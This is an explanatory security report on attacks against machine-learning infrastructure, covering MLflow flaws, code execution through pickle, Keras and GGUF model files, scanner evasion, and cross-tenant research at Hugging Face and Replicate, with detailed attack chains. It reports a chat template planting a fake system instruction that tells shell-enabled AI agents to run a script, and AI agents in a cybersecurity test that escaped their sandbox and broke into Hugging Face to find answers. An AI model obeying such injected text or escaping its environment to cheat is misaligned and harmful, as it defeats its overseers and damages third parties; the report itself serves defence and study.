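CrowdSec also classifies 79% of the attempts as aimed at taking over infrastructure and only 5% at stealing data, but it does not explain how it sorted them. The public demonstration of the flaw is a single request that checks whether the server will list its jobs, and nobody can tell from such a request what the sender planned to do next. The safest reading is that people were looking for vulnerable servers and some probably meant to return.

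The evidence of harm is stronger for another flaw, CVE-2026-64849, which attackers used in August 2026 to steal cloud credentials. It involved webhooks, messages that MLflow sends to a web address the user chooses when something in the registry changes. MLflow's webhook test sends a trial message and shows the user the reply. An attacker could enter a harmless-looking address that redirected the message to the instance metadata service. MLflow checked only the original address, then followed the redirect and showed the attacker the reply, which could contain the machine's temporary credentials.

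The security company watchTowr saw attackers do this against cloud servers within hours of the flaw receiving a CVE number, as Arghire reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies two weeks to install the fix, version 3.15.0. watchTowr considers all earlier versions affected, but Rapid7 gives 3.3.0 as the first affected version.

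According to Rapid7, an attacker could exploit the faulty redirect without credentials only where the login was off. The attacks therefore had two causes, the software flaw and the missing login. Turning the login on would have helped only if the operator also changed the password. Every affected version came out before MLflow removed the default administrator password, "password1234", which an attacker would already have known. Amazon's newer metadata service, designed to stop relayed requests, should also have blocked the theft.

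CrowdSec suggests that the number of exposed MLflow servers is limited but gives no total. The 129 addresses it reports belong to attackers, not victims.

### Ray, Jupyter and MLflow compared

Access to any of the three can lead to an organization's cloud account. Only Jupyter has long required authentication by default.

| Program | Authentication by default | What access gives | Evidence of attacks |
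|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | None before version 2.52.0, then optional. Since 2.59.0, on for small local clusters but not for every cluster | Code execution on the head node and workers, and the credentials stored there | Hundreds of compromised clusters in early 2024, a second campaign in 2025 and worms since then |
| Jupyter | Token required since version 4.3, unless the operator sets a password or turns authentication off | A shell with the owner's permissions | Several campaigns since 2023, which researchers observed mainly on honeypots |
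| MLflow | None. The optional login had a public administrator password until version 3.16.1 | Reading, changing and deleting experiments and models. On some older versions, also the host's files, code execution or cloud credentials | Attempts to bypass the login from July 2026 and theft of cloud credentials in August 2026 |

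## How can loading a model run an attacker's code?

An intruder who replaces a model in an MLflow registry can sometimes take over the machine that loads it. Most of a trained model consists of numbers, called weights, but a program that uses the model also needs instructions for combining the layers, preparing the input and, for a chatbot, formatting the conversation. Developers like to ship all of this in one download, and many formats store some of it as code.

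### What happens when Python loads a pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out one by one. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes the two instructions that matter most here. One fetches a function by name, importing its package if necessary, and the other calls that function with arguments taken from the file. Harmless model files need both instructions to rebuild their tables of weights, but the file's author chooses the function, and ordinary pickle loading accepts any function on the machine.

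Suppose somebody publishes a "model" that only prints the word "Hello". When a user loads it, the following happens:

1. The loader reads an instruction that names `print`, Python's function for displaying text.
2. Python looks the function up among the modules it has already loaded and hands it to the loader.
3. The loader reads the word "Hello" from the file and keeps it as the argument.
4. The loader reads the instruction to call the function, and "Hello" appears on the screen.
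5. The loader reaches the end of the file and returns the result. Since `print` returns nothing, the user gets an empty value where the model should be.

An attacker would name a function in the model file that runs operating-system commands. The function runs while the model is loading, so checking the model afterward is too late. The attacker could also add the instructions for a working model after the function, so that the user noticed nothing wrong.

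### Other ways a model can carry code

Many models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, have designs that the standard libraries don't support. Their developers include Python files with the weights, and a configuration file specifies which ones the loader should run. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run these files only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`.

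Attackers have used this setting without using pickle. In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, Antipov (2026) reports that researchers at Pluto Security found 31 repositories imitating small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. The malicious code ran before the loader looked for weights. The most popular repository had no weights, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner.

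Leaving the setting off has not always protected users. In July 2026, Zafran Security described flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image models, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. The library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another, so an attacker could get code past the check. One way was to change the configuration file in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two requests. Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, moved the check to the point where the code loads.

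Loading a model can also run code when it is stored in some formats that look like plain data. Keras, a library for building neural networks, describes a model's layers in JSON, a text format for structured data. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found that an attacker could list one of Python's functions for running commands as a layer in this description, and Keras would call it while loading the model. Keras was using the JSON, which cannot execute anything by itself, as instructions for finding and calling functions, much as pickle does with its own files.

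Language models usually come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the user's messages into the text the model reads. People who run language models on their own computers mostly share them as GGUF files, which contain the template. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two attackers who misused the template. One wrote a template that inserted a fake system instruction in response to a trigger phrase, directing any AI agent with shell access to download and run a script. The other hid a Windows trojan after the weights, in a part of the file that loaders never read, and later changed the template so that the model began its answers with a command that would unpack the trojan.

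In both cases, the agent or the user still had to carry out the command, because loading the file did not run the attacker's code. Programs such as llama.cpp process templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system, but some servers use an unrestricted engine, where a malicious template could run code directly.

Replicate's customers package their models as container images, which are code by definition, so Replicate could not keep customers' code out by choosing a safer file format.

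### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes the format's layout. A file begins with the size of its header. The header lists the name and data type of each tensor (a block of numbers), and the numbers follow. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader has nothing to execute. The loader also rejects a file with extra bytes after the last tensor, so an attacker can't hide anything there, as the trojan's author did in GGUF.

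The drawback is that the file doesn't contain the model's design. For a common design, the code is already in a library the user has installed. For an unusual one, the code often comes from the same stranger as the weights. Digregorio and colleagues point out that this only moves the problem of trust to another file. The chat template is also in a separate file. Loading a model from a repository can therefore run an attacker's Python even if the weights are safe.

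Pickle is still common, but measurements of its use are old and rather rough. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found 22,834 model files in 4,023 Hugging Face repositories and classified 59% as using unsafe formats; the rest were safetensors. The 59% overstates pickle's share because it includes ONNX, which limits a model to a fixed set of mathematical operations and which Digregorio and colleagues consider one of the safer choices. The share has probably fallen since, because Hugging Face's main libraries now save models as safetensors by default, according to Pyrastra's blog post *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*. But old pickle files remain online, and old scripts still load them.

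### How well restricted loading works

PyTorch, the library behind most of these pickle files, has a restricted loading mode for people who cannot avoid them. According to PyTorch's documentation, the loader in this mode can import only the functions needed to rebuild tensors and a few simple types. In the example above, it would stop at the name `print`.

The mode became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. PyTorch's developers had warned users about the change since version 2.4 because it would break existing programs. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* called the old default "inherently unsafe" and cited an intern at ByteDance who had attacked large clusters. Programs running on older versions still have to request the restriction. As late as 2026, Microsoft's ONNX Runtime project was adding that request to some of its scripts in *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*.

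Researchers have found serious flaws in the restricted mode itself:

- In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious model could run code even with the restriction on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives this flaw a severity score of 9.3. Version 2.6 fixed it, so users who had turned the mode on early, as a precaution, had less protection than they thought.
- Before version 2.10, a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code that way, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026). Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists two releases of that operating system that still contained vulnerable versions of PyTorch.

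The more ordinary weakness is that people turn the restriction off. Pradhan and colleagues cite a test in which the restriction rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face because they used functions outside its list. Some popular libraries, including FastAI, come with instructions to disable it. An attacker can put the same instruction in a model's description, and a user who has followed it for harmless models has little reason to be suspicious.

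Pradhan and colleagues also say their attack is the first to get past the restricted mode. They replaced one of the permitted functions with a version that runs any code it receives, and the mode then flagged only 39 of 1,000 malicious models. However, the victim first has to install a tampered Python package from the attacker. An attacker who can persuade a user to do that can usually put the malicious code in the package and doesn't need a model. The attack shows that checking a function's name doesn't help if somebody has changed the function, but it reveals little else about the restricted mode.

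Keras has a similar setting called "safe mode", which had a worse record in 2025. Digregorio and colleagues found three ways around it. In one of them, Keras accepted the setting for files in an older format but silently ignored it. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary, and that "models are code". Keras's developers fixed all three flaws anyway. The name still reassures people. When the researchers showed 53 practitioners two scripts that differed only in this setting, average comfort with loading a stranger's model was 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on.

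### Why scanners miss malicious models

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with several tools. One is picklescan, which reads a pickle's instructions without running them and checks the functions they refer to against lists of permitted and forbidden ones. Others come from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Since October 2025 the site has also displayed results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus programs.

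A list of forbidden functions is hard to complete because many functions can run code. Every scanner looks for the few obvious ones in Python, but testing tools, installers and mathematics packages also contain functions that start a program or evaluate text as code, often several calls removed from the function the pickle names. Each package a user installs may add more, and an attacker needs only one that the scanner's developers missed. Pradhan and colleagues searched Python's public package index for the word "execute" and found 20 packages an attacker could use.

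A list of permitted functions is safer because it excludes functions nobody has considered, but it also produces false alarms for harmless models that use an unfamiliar library. Fickling, one of the scanners that Pradhan and colleagues tested, flagged all 3,000 of their malicious models, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 popular models that were presumably harmless, so many that few people would keep reading its warnings.

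In the same test, picklescan and Protect AI's scanner, ModelScan, detected none of the 3,000 malicious models. ModelTracer, which loads each model and monitors its behavior, detected 2,681 and raised no false alarms. This approach takes more computing power, and because it runs the attacker's code, the scanner needs its own sandbox. Malware can also hide its malicious behavior while it is being monitored. The researchers then uploaded sample models to Hugging Face. The site's version of picklescan flagged two of the three types of attack. No scanner on the site flagged the third, which relied on a tampered package.

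Other evasions exploit differences in how scanners and loaders read the same file. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face with deliberately broken pickles. A loader runs instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before reaching the damage. CNCF's *nullifAI* records that Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and that picklescan's developers improved its handling of broken files. In August, *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) argued that lists of this kind are inherently incomplete, and demonstrated further evasions that used errors and overlooked functions in common packages.

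Digregorio and colleagues found that Picklescan recognized a malicious pickle when its name ended in ".pkl" or ".pt", but labelled the same file "not a pickle" when it ended in ".skops". Hugging Face introduced the Skops format as a secure way to share models. None of the scanners supported it, so two malicious Skops files went unchecked, but Hugging Face labelled them "Safe". Most of the practitioners in the survey said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with scanners.

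### How many malicious models are there?

In early 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. Its main example was a PyTorch model that opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network. JFrog let the model connect from a honeypot containing fake secrets, but nobody sent a command before the connection ended a day later. JFrog says the 100 models had real, harmful payloads, but also that most "malicious" payloads came from researchers or people hunting for rewards. These statements are hard to reconcile, and criminals had probably uploaded far fewer than 100 models.

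Larger counts of unsafe models are usually counts of scanner warnings, which a harmless model can easily trigger. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. In Digregorio and colleagues' test, Protect AI's scanner marked a Keras model as suspicious because it contained a custom function that did nothing. Studies that looked for malicious code found far fewer models. One found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring Hugging Face, and another found 14 among 12,793 models.

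The cases from late 2026 look much more like ordinary crime. The 31 repositories reported by Pluto Security appeared from September onwards, and the attacker uploaded 19 of them after Hugging Face removed the first group. The most popular had 28,412 downloads. Antipov reports that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, and that nine machines, apparently from one cluster, began mining at the same time and stopped about six minutes later. These findings are better evidence of real victims than any download count.

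Düzgün's scan in November 2026 covered all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads between them. The headline refers to "2400+ victims", although the text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The people who downloaded the files were not necessarily infected either, because the attacker switched on the template only on 26 November and earlier copies had no command to unpack the trojan. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found an identical copy of one model still available from Ollama, with 173 downloads.

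Attackers may also inflate download counts to make a model look trustworthy. A fake OpenAI repository had 244,000 downloads in May 2026, and the security company HiddenLayer found that this count may have been inflated, according to Claw Times, a minor news site. Most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated.

Together, these reports describe roughly 250 malicious models and repositories since 2024, including some duplicates and many researchers' demonstrations. That is a very small share of more than three million, but nobody knows how many malicious ones the scanners have missed.

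### When the platform loads the model

When someone downloads and loads a malicious model, its code runs with their permissions, on a machine that may hold their passwords and cloud credentials. The attacker first has to attract that person, so many of these models imitate well-known ones. A warning label or a safe default can help, because the victim does not want the code to run.

On a hosting platform, an attacker can upload a model and then ask the platform to run it. The attacker doesn't have to trick anyone with a fake name, and a warning label doesn't help because only the attacker sees it. The code also runs inside the platform's network, where it may be able to reach other tenants' data.

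Some attackers now write models for such environments. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 JFrog found a fake Llama model that an AI agent had built and uploaded. The model collected the settings of the container it ran in and the token that identifies a pod to Kubernetes. The agent tested the model on its own machine and accidentally published its own keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model, which contained no weights and looked for shared model storage and database settings that seemed to belong to one hosting platform. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no victims. Pluto Security's attacker also targeted servers, mainly ones running the model-serving programs Xinference and GPUStack, and later published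 a version that could escape its container.

Platforms also load strangers' files for reasons other than running a customer's model. In 2024, HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model to attack the service that converts models on Hugging Face to safetensors, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The service had to load the model's pickle file before converting it, so the move to a safe format created another place where a stranger's code could run. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* describes how intruders used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

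## How could an uploaded model reach other customers at Hugging Face?

Hugging Face stores models for download and runs many of them on its own machines. In April 2024, Wiz described how its researchers had uploaded a malicious model to find out what it could reach there.

Wiz researchers looked at three Hugging Face products. The Inference API lets a visitor try a model from its web page without installing anything. Inference Endpoints runs a model on dedicated infrastructure for production use. Spaces hosts small applications, usually model demonstrations. The inference attack Wiz describes went through the Inference API, so it is weak evidence about Inference Endpoints.

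### From a gpt2 model to the node's identity

The researchers copied gpt2, an early language model from OpenAI, along with the configuration files that specify how to run it. They changed the copy to open a reverse shell when loaded, and uploaded it as a private model in pickle format. When they sent it a prompt through the Inference API, Hugging Face loaded the file and the shell opened. They then made a more convenient version by altering the functions in Hugging Face's Python code that handled the model's answers. This version answered ordinary questions normally, but when a message contained a secret keyword, it ran a command and returned the output.

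Hugging Face's policy allowed this step. The company ran pickle models for its users even when its scanners had marked the models as dangerous, so the damage depended on what the code could reach.

The shell was in a pod on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Nothing blocked pods from using the instance metadata service, so the researchers obtained the node's temporary credentials from it. Wiz calls this a common "misconfiguration (/ insecure default)", and both labels fit. Hugging Face could have blocked such requests, but Trinh and Nguyen (2023) found in *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* that EKS had no default mechanism to stop them. Any pod, however few privileges it had, could therefore use the AWS privileges of the node it ran on.

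The researchers next used the AWS credentials to get into the cluster's control plane. Nodes have to communicate with the control plane, so EKS accepts a node's AWS identity as proof that the caller is a node. Trinh and Nguyen explain that the cluster checks the caller's identity with AWS and then looks up the matching role in Kubernetes. It does not check what the caller may do in AWS, so removing all of a node's AWS permissions would still leave this route open. Trinh and Nguyen knew of no practical way for a customer to close it.

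Wiz's researchers also needed the cluster's name to create a valid cluster token, and their guesses failed. But the node's identity had permission by default to list the account's virtual machines, and a tag on those machines contained the name.

They used the token to list all the pods in the cluster, find their own and read the secrets associated with it. A node has a legitimate reason to see such secrets, since it starts the pods and supplies them with what they need. But Kubernetes normally lets a node change only its own record and the pods assigned to it.

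Trinh and Nguyen had found a way around that limit a year earlier. Each pod can have a service account, an identity for the programs inside it, and a node may request tokens for the service accounts of its own pods. In a test cluster, they started from a pod with minimal rights, requested the token of a privileged pod on the same node and gained full control of the cluster. Most operators don't mind which node a pod runs on, so a stranger's model can end up next to a pod with much greater rights. Wiz does not describe taking this step at Hugging Face.

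The researchers stayed in the pod and used the node's credentials to impersonate the node. Wiz writes in its introduction that they used "container escape techniques", but none of the steps it describes is a container escape in the usual sense. The researchers did not exploit a flaw in the container runtime, the software that starts containers, and they do not describe running code on the node. Neither a kernel update nor a stronger sandbox that still let the pod use the metadata service would have stopped them.

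### The registry shared by customers' builds

A customer can create a Space by supplying a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a container image. Some instructions run while Hugging Face builds the image, and another names the program to start when the container runs. The researchers first put their code in that program. They found the running container restrictive and well isolated, so they moved the code into the build.

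The build machine had a network connection to an internal registry, where Hugging Face stored finished images. A build could read and overwrite all of the other customers' images there. Wiz blames "insufficient scoping", meaning that Hugging Face had not restricted each build to its own images.

The running Space and the build probably differed because a running application has no need to write to the registry, while a build has to store its result somewhere. Hugging Face seems to have trusted the build as part of its own infrastructure, even though the customer had written the build's instructions.

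An attacker who could read the registry could copy the code of other people's applications, along with any passwords their developers had left in the images. Being able to overwrite images was more dangerous, because the next time the platform started a Space from a replaced image, the attacker's code would run with that Space's secrets. Isolation between running Spaces would not prevent this, since the code would already be inside the Space. An intruder who replaces a model in an open MLflow registry can reach other machines in much the same way.

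### What Wiz demonstrated

The researchers obtained a node's identity, some secrets and write access to other customers' images, but they do not describe opening another customer's private model or replacing anybody's image.

Wiz's descriptions of the result differ. The April 2024 article says that the researchers "could gain" access to other customers' models, and that secrets in shared environments "may often lead" to cross-tenant access. An entry in Wiz's database of cloud incidents lists access to other customers' models, Spaces and datasets among the things the researchers achieved, but calls the attack through the registry theoretical.

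The more cautious version fits the published steps better. Wiz does not identify the secrets it read, so nobody outside the two companies can judge what access those secrets would have given. The researchers may have seen more than they published, or they may have stopped once they knew they could go further, which is good practice when the data belongs to others. Either way, the isolation between tenants had failed, because an unknown customer's model had the identity of a machine in a cluster that served other customers.

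### Why Hugging Face ran models it had flagged

In a post published alongside the research, Hugging Face acknowledged "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments" and said it had resolved all issues related to the exploit. It also said it now used Wiz's products to find vulnerabilities and check its cloud settings. The two companies were therefore business partners when they published their accounts, and both had reasons to present the episode as a success.

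Most of the post is about pickle. Hugging Face said it could ban the format, do nothing or find "a middle ground". It chose the middle ground "for now" because people in AI still used pickle often, and many of those uses were low-risk or only for testing. The company would scan files, label the dangerous ones and promote safetensors. It also said it had to "significantly segment and enhance security" in the areas where models run. It did not rule out ending support for pickle later. It also complained that large technology and security companies had left it to deal with the problem mostly alone.

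This is a reasonable argument for letting people share pickle files, but a weaker one for running flagged files on shared machines. Hugging Face could have kept flagged models available for download, with their warnings, and refused to load them in the Inference API. The owner of a harmless model flagged by mistake would have lost only the convenience of trying it on the website. The company was right that it also needed stronger separation around the models it ran, since an attacker can often get a malicious pickle past the scanners.

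### The theft of Spaces secrets in May 2024

On 31 May 2024, less than two months after Wiz's publication, Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had gained unauthorized access to Spaces. Applications in Spaces often need tokens or keys for other services, which their owners store as "secrets" outside the public code. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*, the company had "suspicions" that the intruder had reached some of these secrets, and the number of affected users was unconfirmed. SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* states the exposure as fact in its headline, and reports that Hugging Face revoked the tokens it found among the compromised secrets and notified the affected users.

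One possible route was Gradio, Hugging Face's software for giving a model a web interface. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets from Hugging Face* (2024) comes from researchers who reported two serious Gradio flaws to the company in December 2023 and showed that an attacker could use them to steal Spaces secrets. Hugging Face fixed Gradio promptly, but this did not automatically update applications that already included the old version, and the researchers found that the flaws still worked on Spaces until shortly before they wrote.

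Nobody has confirmed that the intruder used these flaws. If the intruder did use them, the isolation between Spaces may have held, because an outsider could have stolen the secrets from each application through its own web page. The public accounts also don't connect the incident to the weaknesses Wiz had found.

Hugging Face responded mainly by changing how it handled credentials. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* quotes it as saying that it had moved Spaces secrets into a key management service and become better at finding and cancelling leaked tokens. It also abolished tokens belonging to a whole organization, partly to make activity easier to trace. It planned to replace its older "classic" tokens with fine-grained ones, which can carry narrower permissions. In July 2026 it added ready-made sets of permissions to make fine-grained tokens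 easier to create, as Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) explains, though one set gives full access.

### The intrusion through datasets in July 2026

More than two years after Wiz's research, intruders used the metadata-service route to move through Hugging Face's systems in a real attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

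The agents had found account credentials that users had accidentally made public, and they got in by uploading datasets. Hugging Face's dataset server reads uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview them. Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test* says that the agents first tried a dataset that pointed the server at the metadata service, as if the data were stored there. The server accepted only addresses on Hugging Face's own platform, so it rejected the dataset.

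Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July, describes the two methods that worked. In the first, a dataset pointed to files on the server itself, which the address check did not cover. The server returned their contents, including production credentials, without running any of the agents' code. In the second, the agents hid a command in a field of the dataset's description, and the server evaluated it as a template. OpenAI says its agents eventually ran code on 41 of the dataset server's workers.

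The agents then used the metadata service to get the node's credentials and authenticated to the cluster as the node, as Wiz's researchers had done. In an August 2026 update, Trinh and Nguyen call this the "exact path" they had described in 2023. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face blocked pods across the cluster from reaching the metadata service only after the incident. That is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's 2024 statement that it had resolved all the issues. The company may have secured the clusters that ran models but not the one that processed datasets.

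The node's identity was not enough by itself. OpenAI reports that the cluster let one agent read the records of its own node and pod, but refused its requests for wider lists and for secrets. Other agents got further because of permissions that Hugging Face had granted to its own software, as trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) explains:

1. The agents used the node's identity to request tokens for the service accounts of a storage driver, which connects pods to their disks. The cluster issued tokens valid for 24 hours.
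2. The storage driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agents used it to create a privileged pod with access to all of the node's files, and from there they took root on the node. They repeated this on eleven nodes.
3. They read the cluster's secrets. One record alone held 136 keys, including a credential for an internal connector that several clusters shared and that had administrator rights.
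4. They also found the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, and began to forge their own.

The second step was a full container escape. The cluster's rules allowed the storage driver to create the privileged pod, so the escape did not require a flaw in the container runtime either. Trinh and Nguyen had warned in November 2023 that a common tool for managing certificates had similarly broad rights over pods, and that an attacker who stole its token could take control of the cluster.

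The accounts differ on how much control the agents gained. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by trackr.live, they became administrators of two clusters within one second. OpenAI says they gained administrator-level access to one cluster, which it at one point calls "read-only inventory access", and created a privileged pod in another.

Unlike Wiz's research, this intrusion led to documented access to other people's data. OpenAI reports that an agent used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The agents also copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. trackr.live counts five datasets of apparent test material as customer content. noze interprets the timeline as showing that customer and partner data was unaffected, even though the private file came from a user's account. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets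 or Spaces.

Once inside, the agents made most of their progress with valid credentials and excessive permissions, as trackr.live argues. But they needed two software flaws in the dataset server to get in, so configuration explains only part of the incident. The agents were also unusually persistent. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, most of which failed. Anzenna cautions that 4,914 of these came before the agents had touched Hugging Face, so the total does not measure how many attacks the company's defences faced.

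Hugging Face closed the two ways into the dataset server, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. During the attack, its security software had linked the warning signs but had not paged anyone.

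## How could an uploaded model reach other customers at Replicate?

Replicate runs models for people who do not want to manage GPUs. Customers can send prompts over the internet to public models or to models they upload, which they can keep private. Wiz's researchers twice used an uploaded model to reach other customers' requests, by a different route each time. They reported the first route to Replicate in January 2024 and published it that May in *The risk in malicious AI models*.

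### What a customer uploads

Replicate's customers upload whole containers, so the researchers didn't need to hide their code in a model file, as they had at Hugging Face. Customers build these containers with Cog, Replicate's open-source packaging tool, which saves them from writing a Dockerfile and from working out which versions of Python, PyTorch and NVIDIA's software are compatible.

According to Replicate's *Cog*, the developer supplies a short configuration file and some Python code. The configuration file specifies which packages the model needs and whether it uses a GPU. The Python code has two main functions. One loads the model into memory when the container starts, and the other runs on each input and returns the result. Cog packs all this into a container image and adds a small web server that passes incoming requests to the second function.

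The developer can write anything in these functions. Code that opens a shell is ordinary Python, just like code that processes a photograph, so a platform that accepts one has to accept the other. The researchers built a malicious Cog container, uploaded it and sent it a request through Replicate's normal interface. They were soon running commands as root inside the container, without yet having exploited any flaw.

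After the publication, Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told Montalbano of the news site Dark Reading that companies should move to safer model formats such as safetensors. That change would not have kept customers' code out of Replicate. Luttwak's other recommendation, that a platform should assume a customer's model may be malicious and keep it away from everyone else's data, fits the case much better.

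### The barriers that held

The container ran in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster in Google's cloud, and the researchers made little progress at first. The pod was unprivileged, so they could not easily escape to the node. It also had no Kubernetes service account, so they could not communicate with the cluster's control plane.

On the internal network, the researchers found a server running Redis, which keeps data in memory so that other programs can read and change it quickly. The server required a password, which they could not find in their pod. Wiz later estimated that some 60,000 of the roughly 330,000 Redis servers exposed to the internet had no authentication, according to iTnews' *Ancient, critical "RediShell" bug menaces thousands of servers*.

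An auditor with a checklist would probably have passed Replicate on all three points.

### A network shared with a neighbour

The researchers found the Redis server by listing their container's network connections, one of which was already open and belonged to a process they could not see.

The process was in a neighbouring container in the same pod. The two containers shared a network, as containers in a pod do, but each had its own list of processes, so the researchers could see the connection but not the program using it. Wiz writes that development teams often don't know about the shared network, and it had seen the problem often enough to build a training exercise around it.

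The researchers needed extra permissions, as well as a shared network, to read their neighbour's traffic. Linux divides the powers of the root account into units called capabilities, and Replicate's model containers had two that concern networking. One lets a program capture and forge raw packets, and the other lets it change network settings. A model needs neither to answer a prompt. These capabilities let the researchers record the traffic on the neighbour's connection. It was unencrypted, and they recognized the commands as Redis commands.

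The commands showed that Redis was managing a queue. Requests have to wait because models take time to run and GPUs are scarce. The neighbouring container presumably ran Replicate's own software, which fetched requests from the queue and passed them to the customer's model.

If so, Replicate had made a sensible choice. In 2024, Replicate's *Containers for machine learning*, a description of Cog for its users, still advertised a built-in worker that fetched jobs from Redis, a feature Cog has since dropped. Such a worker would need access to the queue from inside the customer's container, where the customer's code runs. By using a separate container, Replicate kept the Redis password out of the customer's reach. But the neighbouring container had already logged in with the password, and it kept the connection open.

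### How the researchers used the open connection

Redis checks a password when a program logs in, then accepts further commands on the same connection without checking it again. The two ends of the connection number the data they exchange, and the receiver accepts a packet if its addresses and numbers fit. Someone elsewhere on the internet would have to guess the numbers, but the researchers could read them from the traffic, and their container had the same network address as the neighbour's. They inserted a harmless request for server information into the connection, and Redis responded.

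After looking around the server, the researchers concluded that the queue held requests and responses for multiple customers. They must have seen some sign of those customers, though not necessarily their prompts.

To demonstrate cross-tenant access without touching a stranger's data, the researchers targeted a request from a second account of their own. Each request in the queue contained:

- identifiers for the model
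- the prompt
- some details about the user who had sent it
- a webhook, the web address to notify when there was news of the result

The researchers wanted to replace the webhook with the address of a server they controlled. The queue accepted new entries but did not allow changes to old ones, so they sent Redis a short script that found the request, removed it, changed the address and put the request back. Replicate then processed it as usual, and the researchers' server received the prompt, followed by the model's output.

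The server could also alter the output. A webhook normally delivers only a copy of the output, so this suggests that Replicate's systems relied on the address to collect the output for the customer.

### How much could an attacker have reached?

Wiz says the attack would have given access to the prompts and results of *all* Replicate's customers, but it demonstrated only that one of its own accounts could intercept a single request from another. The larger claim rests on the researchers' finding that the queue was shared, though Wiz's description of that finding mentions only "multiple customers". The claim is still plausible, because the script that found the second account's request could have looked for anyone else's in the same queue, and nothing in Wiz's write-up suggests that Redis limited the login to particular customers.

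Prompts can contain personal details, business documents or anything else people type into an application built on Replicate. Altered outputs could do more harm than stolen ones when a customer's software acts on the answer without a person checking it.

The danger to private models is easier to overstate. Wiz says an attacker could have queried them, which might reveal something about the data used to train them. But querying a model does not copy its weights, and none of the published steps touched stored weights. The Hacker News wrote more loosely that attackers could have gained "access to proprietary AI models". Montalbano reported that the researchers were able to query other models and modify their output, but did not mention that the request the researchers redirected was their own.

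In May 2025 Wiz told Redis's developers about a flaw, present in every release, that let any logged-in user run code on the Redis server's machine by sending it a script in the Lua language. The researchers had used a Lua script to redirect the request at Replicate more than a year earlier, so an attacker who knew of the flaw then could perhaps have taken over the machine that ran the queue.

### What Replicate fixed

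Replicate deployed a full mitigation within 24 hours, Nick Stenning writes in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a post on the company's blog. The company encrypted all internal traffic and removed certain network privileges from the model containers. Without those privileges, a container cannot capture its neighbour's packets or forge new ones. Encryption makes captured packets unreadable, and the receiver rejects forged ones because the sender does not have the key. Making both changes was wise, since either one might later fail.

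Stenning reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness. Wiz stated without qualification that nobody had compromised customer data, which is harder to establish. Redis would have treated commands inserted into the neighbouring container's connection as coming from Replicate's own software, so an earlier attacker might have left little trace in the logs.

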